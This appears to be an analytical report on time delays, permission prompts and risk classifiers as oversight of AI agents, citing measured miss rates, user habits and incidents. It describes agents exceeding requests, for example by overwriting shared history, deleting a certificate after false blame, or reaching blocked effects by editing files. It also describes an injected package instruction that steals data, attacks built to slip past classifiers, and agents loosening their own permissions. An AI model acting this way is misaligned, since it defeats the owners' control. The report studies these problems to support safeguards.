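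In Vorwerck's example of the second case, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had needed his approval, it might have stopped at the first prompt and waited until morning. Three ten-minute countdowns would have delayed it by half an hour at most, but they would have offered little protection while he slept.

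So we can infer little from the 25% about how much countdowns would slow agents down. A ten-minute countdown is much slower than a prompt that somebody answers in five seconds, and much faster than one that waits overnight.

Some of the same users still accept a wait when a mistake would be serious. Zhou goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, so he can read each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, checks every action by hand when an agent works on live systems.

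### The price of an automated check

A risk classifier is a rule set or model that decides which actions are dangerous enough to delay, block or send to a person. Running one also takes time. The classifier Chen and colleagues built adds 1.57 seconds to each step, or 42% of the agent's own time. Over 200 steps, that adds about five minutes, as much as ten 30-second holds. If the software checks every action and holds three for 30 seconds each, the task takes just over 19 minutes, compared with 112.5 minutes if it holds them all.

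LlamaGuard, an older model that Chen and colleagues timed for comparison, was faster, at 0.15 seconds a step, but it outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". Their own model also gives a reason and, when it leaves the decision to a person, writes a question for the user. It outputs its decision before it finishes the explanation, so software could let a harmless action run without waiting for the rest. Both models ran on a single Nvidia A40 processor, and newer hardware would probably be faster.

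### When waiting does harm

The formula for the best delay assumed that every minute of waiting does the same harm. When a task has a deadline, a delay may do no harm until it pushes the task past the deadline, and then ruin the whole task.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone whose clock keeps running while the model thinks. In one task, the agent has to ask the user's colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting had the best overall score but completed none of the time-sensitive tasks.

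The researchers then counted each action as one second, however long the model spent thinking, a method explained in *ARE* (2025). GPT-5's success rate on these tasks rose from 0% to 34%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8% to 27%. Both models date from 2025, and faster ones may meet more of the deadlines, but a 30-second countdown takes 30 seconds however fast the model is.

Those tasks were everyday errands, but the same wait can do far more harm in an emergency. If an agent could restart a failed service in one minute, a ten-minute countdown before the restart would use up most of the 13 minutes of downtime that a 99.99% uptime target allows in three months. If an intruder were copying a gigabyte of customer data a minute, a ten-minute wait before the agent blocked the account would let them copy another ten gigabytes.

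In these cases it is usually better to let the agent take the reversible step at once and delay the permanent one. A security agent could block a suspicious account immediately, because an administrator can unblock it if the user turns out to be an employee, but it should wait before wiping the server. Wrongly blocking many accounts can still do damage, so a rate limit of, say, five accounts an hour would keep the agent from locking out the whole company. The limit would also slow the agent's response to an intruder who controlled 50 accounts, so somebody would have to be on call to raise it.

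A 30-second countdown would make trading agents act on old prices, because prices can change even during IEX's 350-microsecond speed bump. Limits on the number of orders and position size suit these agents better, since ordinary trades go through without waiting.

Delays should never apply to stop commands. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute countdown before disconnecting its router would have cost it about $100 million more.

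### The dispute over general speed limits

Some programmers want to slow agents down even when no single action is dangerous, because they worry that agents write code faster than people can understand it.

Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, argues that human slowness has been useful because a person can add only so many mistakes to a program in a day, and usually fixes some of them when they become painful. Agents can write 20,000 lines in a few hours, so small mistakes pile up before anyone notices. Zechner, who created the agent framework that OpenClaw uses, advises people to limit an agent's daily output to what they can review, and to write the parts that define a system's structure by hand. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal.

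His proposal amounts to a rate limit based on reading speed. If a developer can review 400 lines an hour and spends four hours a day on it, the limit is 1,600 lines a day. Reviewing 20,000 lines would take her more than two working weeks.

In *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* (2026), the software architect Chris Richardson compares a coding agent to a fast car and the code to the road, and he would set different limits for different parts of a program. An agent can go fast on routine code that connects systems, especially if quick tests can catch its mistakes. It should go slowly on code at the core of the business, where a team needs to understand every change. He adds that agents can overload the system that tests and releases new code, in which case writing code faster leads to fewer successful releases.

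In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) argues against holding up agents' changes, drawing on a project at OpenAI. Over five months, a team that started with three engineers had Codex write an entire product of about a million lines, which he estimates took a tenth of the usual time. People may review a change but don't have to, and other agents do most of the reviewing. Few checks can block a change, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He says having so few would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code.

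At first the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor code. It later handed most of that work to agents. If the estimate that the work took a tenth of the usual time leaves out those Fridays, the team was still eight times as fast as usual.

Lopopolo's figures also give a rough idea of how much a reading limit would slow a team down. They work out at about 2,300 lines per engineer per day, not counting code that Codex later replaced. A daily limit of 1,600 lines per engineer would have cut that by at least 30%, and reading those lines would have taken half of each engineer's day. The team would still have been much faster than one writing code by hand.

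*Agents Don't Need to Slow Down. They Need to Learn* (Bob, 2026), a direct reply to Zechner written by an AI agent, recommends automatic checks that block bad code and a store of lessons from past mistakes that the software gives the agent when they are relevant. The post describes more than 1,700 work sessions, a quarter of which recently ended up blocked, but gives no count of the faults that reached users. It also dates the agent's work both to the previous five months and to November 2024, 16 months earlier, so the figures need independent confirmation.

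The main disagreement is whether tests can replace human understanding. Zechner thinks tests written by agents deserve no more trust than the code they check, which leaves people to try out the product by hand. Codex wrote the tests for Lopopolo's product too, although engineers decided what the product had to do. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well a program built this way will hold together over several years. Willison (2026) agrees with Zechner that people are losing track of what their programs do, but isn't convinced that writing code by hand is the best remedy.

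Neither side compares similar teams with and without a speed limit. Lopopolo's argument is strongest for an internal product whose code the team can easily revert. It is much weaker when a bad release deletes customers' data, which is one of the failures Zechner describes. A reading limit might have kept the fault out of the program, but once it is there, the customers need a recovery window.

### Competitors that do not wait

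A company that is willing to accept a delay may still drop it because its competitors don't have one. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, customers' agents bought meals and building work from businesses' agents. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Being first usually gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The paper warns that businesses could end up competing on response speed instead of price or quality.

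In such a market, a restaurant that held each offer for 30 seconds to check the price would lose most of its customers. Newer models may be better at comparing offers. The marketplace could also remove the advantage of responding first by collecting offers for a minute before showing them to the buyer, as CME's auction gathered orders before trading resumed.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected whole institutions to face similar pressure. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), a short talk on an idea he called preliminary, he predicted that companies run by AI would make decisions much faster than companies run by people. He suggested putting AI systems on a "leash" so that they must ask a person before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large payment. The person would have to understand the reasons, costs and benefits, so the AI might need to teach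 them the background and even quiz them.

Requiring an AI to explain each decision before a person approves it would be unusually demanding. If each explanation took 20 minutes, a company making 1,000 such decisions a day would need about 42 people working eight hours each to approve them. The AI would also enforce the rule on itself, so nothing else would stop an AI that ignored it.

Schulman expected a lot of pressure to get rid of the leash because it would slow things down. A law that applied to every company would remove the advantage of dropping it. US trading pauses now work this way because they bind every exchange. But Schulman saw regulation as the most serious flaw in his proposal, because workers would press officials to stop AI from doing jobs it could do well. His example was the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied to keep them.

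## Delaying only the risky actions

Holding three actions in a task instead of all 200 slows the agent much less, but the software has to choose the right three. If a risk classifier misses a dangerous action, that action runs without delay.

### Sorting by reversibility

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, is an agent that browses the web and works with files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe its "action guard", which sorts every action before it runs. Developers give each type of action one of three labels:

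- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The software asks the user to approve it.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling a page. It runs at once.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. A language model looks at the proposed action and decides whether the user must approve it.

The model is needed for the middle group because a click can either open a menu or pay for a flight. The fixed labels save time on all other actions, but nothing checks whether the labels are right. If a developer labels saving a file "never irreversible", the model won't check a save that overwrites the only copy of a contract.

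A model can also do the labelling, with mixed results. Yan had a model sort tools into categories by their names and descriptions, then simulated a user who banned one category of action at a time. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring low-confidence labels to the user cut the misses from 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model had labelled those tools with high confidence.

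AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers of oversight. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own. Medium-risk actions also run, but the software notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the software falls back on a safe default.

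Magentic-UI has no equivalent of the "notify" tier, since its actions either run or wait for the user. A notice about an action already running may come too late to prevent anything. Adding a wait of a minute or two before the action would turn the "notify" tier into a countdown.

### What makes an action risky

Whether an action needs a delay depends on the recipient, the scope of the action, the amount of money involved and whether the user asked for it, as well as whether it can be undone. An agent can't take back a lunch invitation emailed to a colleague or a customer list emailed to a stranger, but only the second email needs a delay.

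Claude Code's automatic check, auto mode, takes several of these into account. According to Anthropic, the classifier now checks whether code is going to a public or private destination before the agent uploads it, and whether there are any unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

Payment amounts are easy to measure, but a large payment can be split into smaller ones. If software holds payments above $100, an agent could pay a $900 bill in ten parts of $90 without triggering a hold. The threshold should apply to the total paid to each recipient over a day or a week.

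The classifier's hardest task is judging whether the user asked for the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which goes far beyond the request.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a command it should block, or the results of earlier commands, where an attacker could plant instructions. So if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

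A command's text also doesn't always show what the command will do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a standard command deletes temporary files and rebuilds the program in one project, but deletes the source code in another because of that project's build instructions.

The Caper system runs each command in a sealed environment with no network connection and records what changes. A model compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves them, Caper keeps them. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

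Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool. Each was paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1% of the harmless ones. Without the record of changes, the same model blocked 62% of the harmless tasks because it could not tell them apart from the dangerous ones.

Caper typically takes about three seconds to decide, so its delay, like IEX's, is short and allows time for an automatic check. Caper can reverse only changes made inside the sealed environment.

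### How often auto mode is right

In its first account of auto mode, in March 2026, Anthropic described a two-stage classifier. The first stage decides quickly and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about it at more length and can let it proceed.

The two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. They missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

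*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher figure from an independent test. The test used 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target, the extent or the risk vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without a check. When the command they expected to use was unavailable, agents sometimes achieved the same effect by editing those files. Of the actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

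Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's August study. Separately, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built synthetic attacks to get past auto mode's classifier. The classifier missed 12% of those attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the files and systems it was protecting.

These figures come from different kinds of cases, so they don't show that auto mode got worse in April and then improved. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests and attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to the difference in workload. The planted commands were "clearly dangerous", which should make them easier to catch. The classifier also changed between March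 and August. An owner who gives vague instructions should probably expect more misses than the August figure suggests.

Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode on their tasks with hidden harm, and 63% of the tasks ended in damage, compared with 72% with no checks. But they ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to judge commands by their text than of how well Anthropic's product works.

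Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Willison objected that if auto mode blocks 89% of dangerous commands, it still lets 11% through. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of passing, an agent that tried three dangerous commands would get at least one through about 30% of the time. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, which limits further attempts, but a dangerous command may already have gotten through by then.

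Willison worries most about attackers. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent that, before running the tests, it must fetch some files with a tool that secretly steals data. He can't see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

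Anthropic's study offers little evidence that a human reviewer will catch what the classifier misses. The testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 planted commands that auto mode allowed.

### How the errors multiply

Suppose the software doesn't block a flagged action but starts a countdown and notifies the owner. A harmful action then stops only if the classifier flags it, the owner answers in time and the owner recognises the danger. The share of harmful actions stopped is therefore:

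share flagged × share answered in time × share recognised

If the classifier flags 89% of dangerous actions, owners answer 80% of the notices in time, and they recognise 13.6% of the dangers, as Anthropic's testers did, the delay would stop about 10% of dangerous actions (0.89 × 0.8 × 0.136). Blocking every flagged action would stop 89%.

The multiplication assumes that people are no better at recognising the dangers the classifier flags than those it misses. In Anthropic's study, testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937), and using that rate still gives about 10%.

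The table compares three ways of handling flagged actions, with the same 89% and 80%.

| Response to a flagged action | Harmful actions stopped if owners recognise 13.6% | Harmful actions stopped if owners recognise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10% | 36% |
| Approval gate | 27% | 53% |
| Automatic block | 89% | 89% |

When owners are inattentive, most of the actions the approval gate stops are ones whose notices nobody answered. Even if owners recognise half the dangers, a countdown stops less than half as many harmful actions as a block does.

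### Whether rarer alerts get more attention

The 13.6% comes from people who saw a stream of mostly harmless prompts. Reviewers might do better if they saw only flagged actions, because they would have fewer to review and a larger share would be dangerous.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier has the error rates that Anthropic reported in March. Out of 10,000 actions, it flags about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. The owner gets about 48 alerts instead of 10,000 prompts, and about one alert in six is for a dangerous action.

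A less accurate classifier loses much of this advantage. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software meant to detect agents under an attacker's control. When 2% of the runs were attacks, one detector produced about 12 false alerts for every real one, although it scored well on a standard measure of accuracy.

People tend to find more of what they are looking for when it is more common. In a data-labelling experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer targets as the share of targets rose, though they also raised more false alarms. In one version, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets. This suggests that sorting agents' actions by risk could help reviewers too.

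The direct evidence is more limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that safety is highest when the software sends people only some of the actions. But the result depends on how the model represents fatigue, and the study had no human participants. In Yan's study, automatic sorting did not help people. However, unrequested actions made up 39% of the prompts before sorting and 70% after, so the study could not show how people treat a rare alert.

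Any improvement may also fade with long-term use. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of agent-written code and found that, among those whose approval rate changed noticeably, most became more likely to approve and checked less closely.

No published study appears to have measured how well people judge agent alerts that arrive only once or twice a day. The closest figure comes from Anthropic, whose testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. At that rate, the countdown in the example would stop 12% of harmful actions instead of 10%.

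### When a delay is better than a block

Blocking works well in Claude Code partly because a wrong block does little harm. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job, so the user may lose only a few seconds. Other wrong refusals do far more harm, such as stopping a payment that a family needs to complete a house purchase.

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged action is harmful, *H* the harm it would do, and *B* the loss from refusing a good action. Let *s* be the share of harmful actions that somebody stops during the delay, and *W* the loss from waiting. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *B* for blocking the action and *W* + *p* × *H* × (1 − *s*) for delaying it. Delaying is better when its expected loss is lower.

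Suppose one flagged action in six is harmful and would cost $1,000, and owners stop 11% of harmful actions during the delay (80% of 13.6%). Delaying a flagged action costs about $149 on average, plus the cost of waiting. If a wrong refusal costs $1, blocking the action costs 83 cents on average, so the software should block it. If a wrong refusal costs $500, blocking costs $417 on average, and delaying is better unless waiting costs more than $268.

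A delay might also suit actions on which automatic checks disagree. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier's first stage flagged, and its second stage then released, about 8% of all harmless actions and 10% of all dangerous ones. Holding these for 30 seconds each would add about 16 holds and eight minutes to a 200-step task. But if owners stopped only 11% of the dangerous actions they were shown, they would catch only about one more dangerous action in 100. Owners would have to be much more attentive for the holds to be worth the interruptions.

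### Holding an agent's corrections

Software can also hold an action until the agent supplies a good reason for it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that had finished a job correctly and then received a message, file or other sign wrongly indicating that their work had caused a problem.

In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. The agent had no replacement, so removing the certificate would leave the site without a secure connection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recognised this and removed the certificate anyway. The right response was to leave it in place and ask for more information, because the facts showing that the certificate was not at fault were on another company's system.

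Mao and colleagues compared several remedies on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four agent programs. With no remedy, the agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. One remedy held any destructive action until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time. This cut the figure to 11.9%. A narrower version, which applied the hold only when the agent already seemed to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence, cut it to 10.8%.

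A written instruction to find new evidence before undoing finished work did nearly as well, at 13.2%, even though nothing enforced it. That rule was still in the agent's context when it was needed, unlike the instruction that Yue's agent lost.

Every accusation in the test was false, so software that refused all corrections would have scored perfectly. In real work, some accusations are justified, and the same hold could keep a faulty program running while the agent looked for evidence. Mao and colleagues leave justified accusations to future work, so the test measures how much damage the hold prevents but not how many useful repairs it would obstruct.

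### Suspicious bank payments in the UK

British banks may delay a suspicious payment while they investigate. They normally have to make or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let them wait until the end of the fourth business day if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer is committing fraud or acting dishonestly.

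Suppose a customer tries to send £12,000 to a builder, using bank details that arrived by email. If the email came from a fraudster, the money may be gone within minutes of the bank paying, but if the email was real and the bank refuses, the builder goes unpaid. During a hold, the bank can ask the customer to phone the builder on a number she already has. The extra days help because someone uses them to get information that neither the bank nor the customer had when she requested the payment.

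The regulations also limit banks' use of holds. A bank must have grounds for suspicion by the end of the next business day, and it may use the extra time only to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police, who can help it decide whether to make the payment. It must also tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges. A bank that held every payment would break the rules and run up costs.

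It is hard to tell how much fraud the holds prevent, because in the same month the UK began requiring banks to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. That gave banks a stronger reason to stop such payments by any means, so a fall in losses would not show how much the holds contributed.

Agent software could copy the bank's question as well as its delay. When an agent queues a payment to a new account, the notice could ask the owner to phone the supplier and confirm the last four digits of the account number, which she could not do by clicking "approve" out of habit.

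## Whether users switch the delays off

A delay protects people only while it is on, and the user it slows down can often turn it off. Few agent products put countdowns on actions, so the closest evidence is how users of coding agents handle permission prompts.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code's users can avoid its permission prompts in several ways. An allow rule lets the software run any command that matches a pattern without asking. Clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt has a similar effect, and starting a session in bypass mode turns off all prompts.

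In the August 2026 post announcing auto mode as the default, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system, such as copying or deleting files. Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

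An allow rule for a single harmless command can be sensible, but many of these rules were far broader. According to the post, 5% of users had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had one allowing any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. A user might write the second kind of rule so that the agent can run tests, but it also lets the agent run a Python program it has written to delete a folder. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect switched off the approval gate for shell commands, while in the second about half had.

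The 62% is harder to interpret, because it groups people who once clicked "don't ask again" on a harmless command with people who always work in bypass mode. The 25% is clearer, though it counts sessions, so heavy users influence it more. Anthropic published all these figures to support replacing the prompts. It also reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

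A countdown might annoy people less than these prompts because it needs no click, or more because it can take longer. A user who is watching the agent can approve a command in a second, but a 30-second countdown makes her wait the full time unless the software lets her end it early.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often as they gained experience with it. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

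One reading is that experienced users stop overseeing the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even these users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. In 32% of cases users wanted to add technical context or correct something, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but the study doesn't count those separately.

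Anthropic prefers a different explanation, that people move from approving actions to monitoring them. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, but someone who lets the agent run has to step in while it is working. The rise in interruptions fits this explanation, though Anthropic acknowledges that it could also come from experienced users giving the agent harder tasks.

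The most experienced users in the study were unusual. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when it was published five months later had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

Users can intervene less without being careless. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

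The study doesn't show whether the interruptions came soon enough to prevent harm. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away for a minute could miss all of it. Monitoring works only if an action can still be undone when the user notices it. Users who no longer approve each action therefore need undo and recovery windows more than those who still do.

### User Account Control in Windows

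Microsoft faced a similar problem with User Account Control (UAC) in Windows Vista. When a program tried to make a change that affected the whole computer, the screen dimmed and Windows asked the user for permission. Many people complained about the prompts, but most left them on. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* reports that UAC was on in 88% of 9 million consumer sessions in late 2007, up from 84%.

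UAC was therefore off in 12% of sessions, about half the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. One likely reason is that Vista's prompts were rarer. Fathi, who ran core Windows development at Microsoft, writes in *User Account Control* that half of all sessions had at least one prompt in the first months after Vista's release, and a third after its first major update. Fathi also admits that the setting to turn UAC off was hard to find.

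Users who left the prompts on didn't necessarily read them. Fathi reports that people with administrator rights approved 89% of prompts at first and 91% after the update. Most of the programs they approved were probably harmless, but in a laboratory study only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

For Windows 7, Microsoft rewrote Vista's permission prompts and made them less frequent. In tests of new designs, 83% of participants could explain why the prompt had appeared. Users could also choose from four levels of prompting, while Vista had offered little choice beyond all prompts or none. The default level, described in Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, asked for permission when a program tried to change the computer but not when the user changed Windows settings.

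Microsoft tested this default on two groups of ordinary users. DeVaan reports in *Update on UAC* that people found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, meaning the time until they turned off the computer, up to a day. About 15% of sessions passed that threshold with every prompt on, compared with about 4% under the new default. The two groups had similar rates of malicious software, but DeVaan doesn't give the group sizes, so the test may have been too small to detect a difference in those rates.

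OSnews objected in *Why Windows 7's Default UAC Is Insecure* that, for the quieter default, Microsoft had exempted its own programs instead of fixing them to need fewer rights, and that users couldn't edit the list of exemptions. The UAC level was also a Windows setting, so in the test version a malicious program could turn off all later prompts without triggering one. DeVaan at first replied that such a program would already have to be running on the computer. About a day later, Microsoft agreed in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* to require confirmation for any change to the level, comparing the setting to a password, which people can change only by entering the old one.

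Computerworld's *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk, says Microsoft* reports that on one day, nearly 23% of the PCs where Microsoft found certain dangerous infections had UAC off. That doesn't show that turning UAC off led to the infections. People who write malicious software had a reason to make it turn UAC off, so the software may have done so after infecting the PCs.

### Why Undo Send is less annoying

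Gmail's Undo Send delays every message, but the sender can start on something else as soon as she presses Send. If she sends 40 emails a day with a ten-second window, Gmail holds her mail for nearly seven minutes in total, but she doesn't have to sit and wait. Forty approval prompts that took five seconds each would use more than three minutes of her attention. She might notice the email delay only when somebody on the phone is waiting for a document.

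Gmail users can't set the send delay to zero, so the fact that they still have it doesn't prove that they like it.

A countdown for an agent could be almost as easy to tolerate if the agent worked on something else and the owner had to act only to cancel. If the agent stopped and the owner sat watching the timer, she would have good reason to switch the countdown off. With an undo window, she wouldn't feel that she was waiting.

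### When the people in charge remove a safeguard

Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* reports that some retailers sold Vista computers with UAC turned off before the buyer had any say. It also says that much of the advice to turn UAC off came from people's first days with a new computer, when installing programs caused unusually many prompts. An agent's owner could make the same mistake if she judges a countdown by the day she sets up her accounts and folders.

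Software companies can also replace a check without making the change obvious. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* found that when Claude was set to "Needs approval", an automated reviewer sometimes approved an action without telling the user. In one case it let Claude create an email draft. A draft does no harm until somebody sends it, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to see every request.

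In a far more costly case, thieves took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency trading platform on the Solana blockchain, on 1 April 2026. Drift announced that the thieves had rapidly taken over its Security Council's administrative powers, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026).

BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that any two of the council's five members could authorise a change to the platform, and that the change took effect at once because the timelock was set to zero. The thieves tricked two members into signing harmful changes in advance. A signature on Solana normally expires within a couple of minutes, but the thieves used a feature that keeps it valid indefinitely, so they could choose when to attack.

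Once in control, they made the platform accept a nearly worthless token of their own as security for loans and inflated the token's price. They also relaxed the withdrawal limits, then emptied the accounts in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. The platform's rate limits gave no protection against someone who could change them immediately.

The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs says Drift removed the delay five days earlier, when it moved the council to a new set-up. Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit* also says the move removed an earlier delay. BlockSec confirms that there was no timelock during the attack but doesn't mention a previous one, so there is better evidence that the delay was missing than that Drift had removed it. All three companies sell security services. Drift moved the council because a member was changing, and it may have dropped the delay even though nobody found it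 annoying.

A two-day timelock like Compound's would have given other members, outside analysts and customers time to notice the transfer of control. One of them would still have had to recognise it as an attack, which the two members who signed it had failed to do.

### Rare and short delays

A weaker delay can stop more harmful actions than a stronger one if users leave it on more often. The share of harmful actions that a delay stops overall is the share attempted while it is on, multiplied by the fraction of those that it stops. For example, if a ten-minute countdown is on for 40% of attempted harmful actions and stops half of those, it stops 20% overall. If a one-minute countdown is on for 90% and stops 30% of those, it stops 27% overall.

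The share of users who keep a delay on can overstate *k*, because the people who switch it off may be the heaviest users. If 10 of 100 users turn it off, and each runs five times as many actions as a user who keeps it on, about 36% of all actions run without a delay.

Delays can be rare if they apply only to irreversible actions. In nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its business customers and other developers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a 200-step task would have one or two delays, and an owner who ran five such tasks a day would get about eight. That is well above the two prompts a session that Windows users tolerated, although a countdown that needs no answer may irritate people less.

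Claude made those judgements about reversibility, so the true share may differ. Short delays help only an owner who is already watching.

Users also need a way to exempt one kind of action without exempting everything. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Codex's automatic reviewer applies to every tool in a session or to none. A user can't turn it on for file searches and leave it off for payments. If a countdown had the same limitation, a user tired of waiting for searches could end up switching off the delay on payments too.

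### Delays that the service applies

Bypass mode removes the prompts in the user's program, but it can't change a delay that another company's servers enforce. Railway's 48-hour window applies whether the agent asks its owner about every command or about none. The owner doesn't have to configure anything, and the window still applies if she switches agents.

However, a service has little information about what the owner asked for, so it can't distinguish a deletion she requested from one the agent started on its own, and it has to delay both. No such service protects the files on her own computer unless she keeps a backup elsewhere. A customer who finds the delay too inconvenient can also move to a provider without one, just as traders in 2010 could send their orders to exchanges that hadn't slowed down.

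### Settings that only an administrator can change

A company can decide for its employees whether delays stay on. DeVaan notes that Windows administrators could force every prompt to stay on. Claude Code also has settings that a company manages centrally, and Anthropic says Garner Health used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. The same controls could keep a countdown on.

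Central control of the delays does little for people who manage their own computers. Fathi reports that in 2008, 75% of Windows machines outside company servers had a single account with full administrator rights. An agent running under such an account may be able to change any setting the account's owner can. Central control also lets one person remove the delay for everybody.

*PegasusAI Studio*, a platform for running scientific computations with agents, protects the settings file from the agent itself.

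*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) explains that agents can freely edit files in the user's project folders but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because doing so could change the agent's own permissions. A user who approves requests out of habit could still let the agent loosen its own rules.

Software can also ignore exemptions that are too broad. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let an agent run any code, then restores them when the user switches to another mode.

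### Delaying changes to the delay

A confirmation like the one Microsoft added to UAC stops a program from changing the setting unnoticed, but an annoyed owner will just confirm. Software could help with both problems by applying a longer delay at once but making any reduction wait until the current delay has passed.

Suppose deleted files stay recoverable for seven days, and any change to that window takes effect a week later. If an agent sets the window to zero and deletes files before the change takes effect, those files still get their full seven days, as long as the new setting doesn't apply to files already deleted. If the agent waits for the change before deleting anything, the owner has a week to see a notice about it. Either way, at least seven days pass between the agent's first step and the first permanent loss. On Google Cloud Storage, an agent with the right permissions would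 need to wait only about 30 seconds for the change to take effect.

The rule makes mistakes slow to fix. An owner who meant to hold payments for 30 minutes but typed 30 days would have to wait a month to correct the setting. The software could cap the wait for any change at, say, three days, but an agent could then get around any longer recovery window in three days.

Some owners would also set the delay to zero in case they needed to act quickly, and leave it there. A temporary exemption might suit them better. An owner clearing out old files could suspend the delay for one folder for an hour, and it would then come back on automatically. The agent could still delete the wrong file in that folder during the hour.

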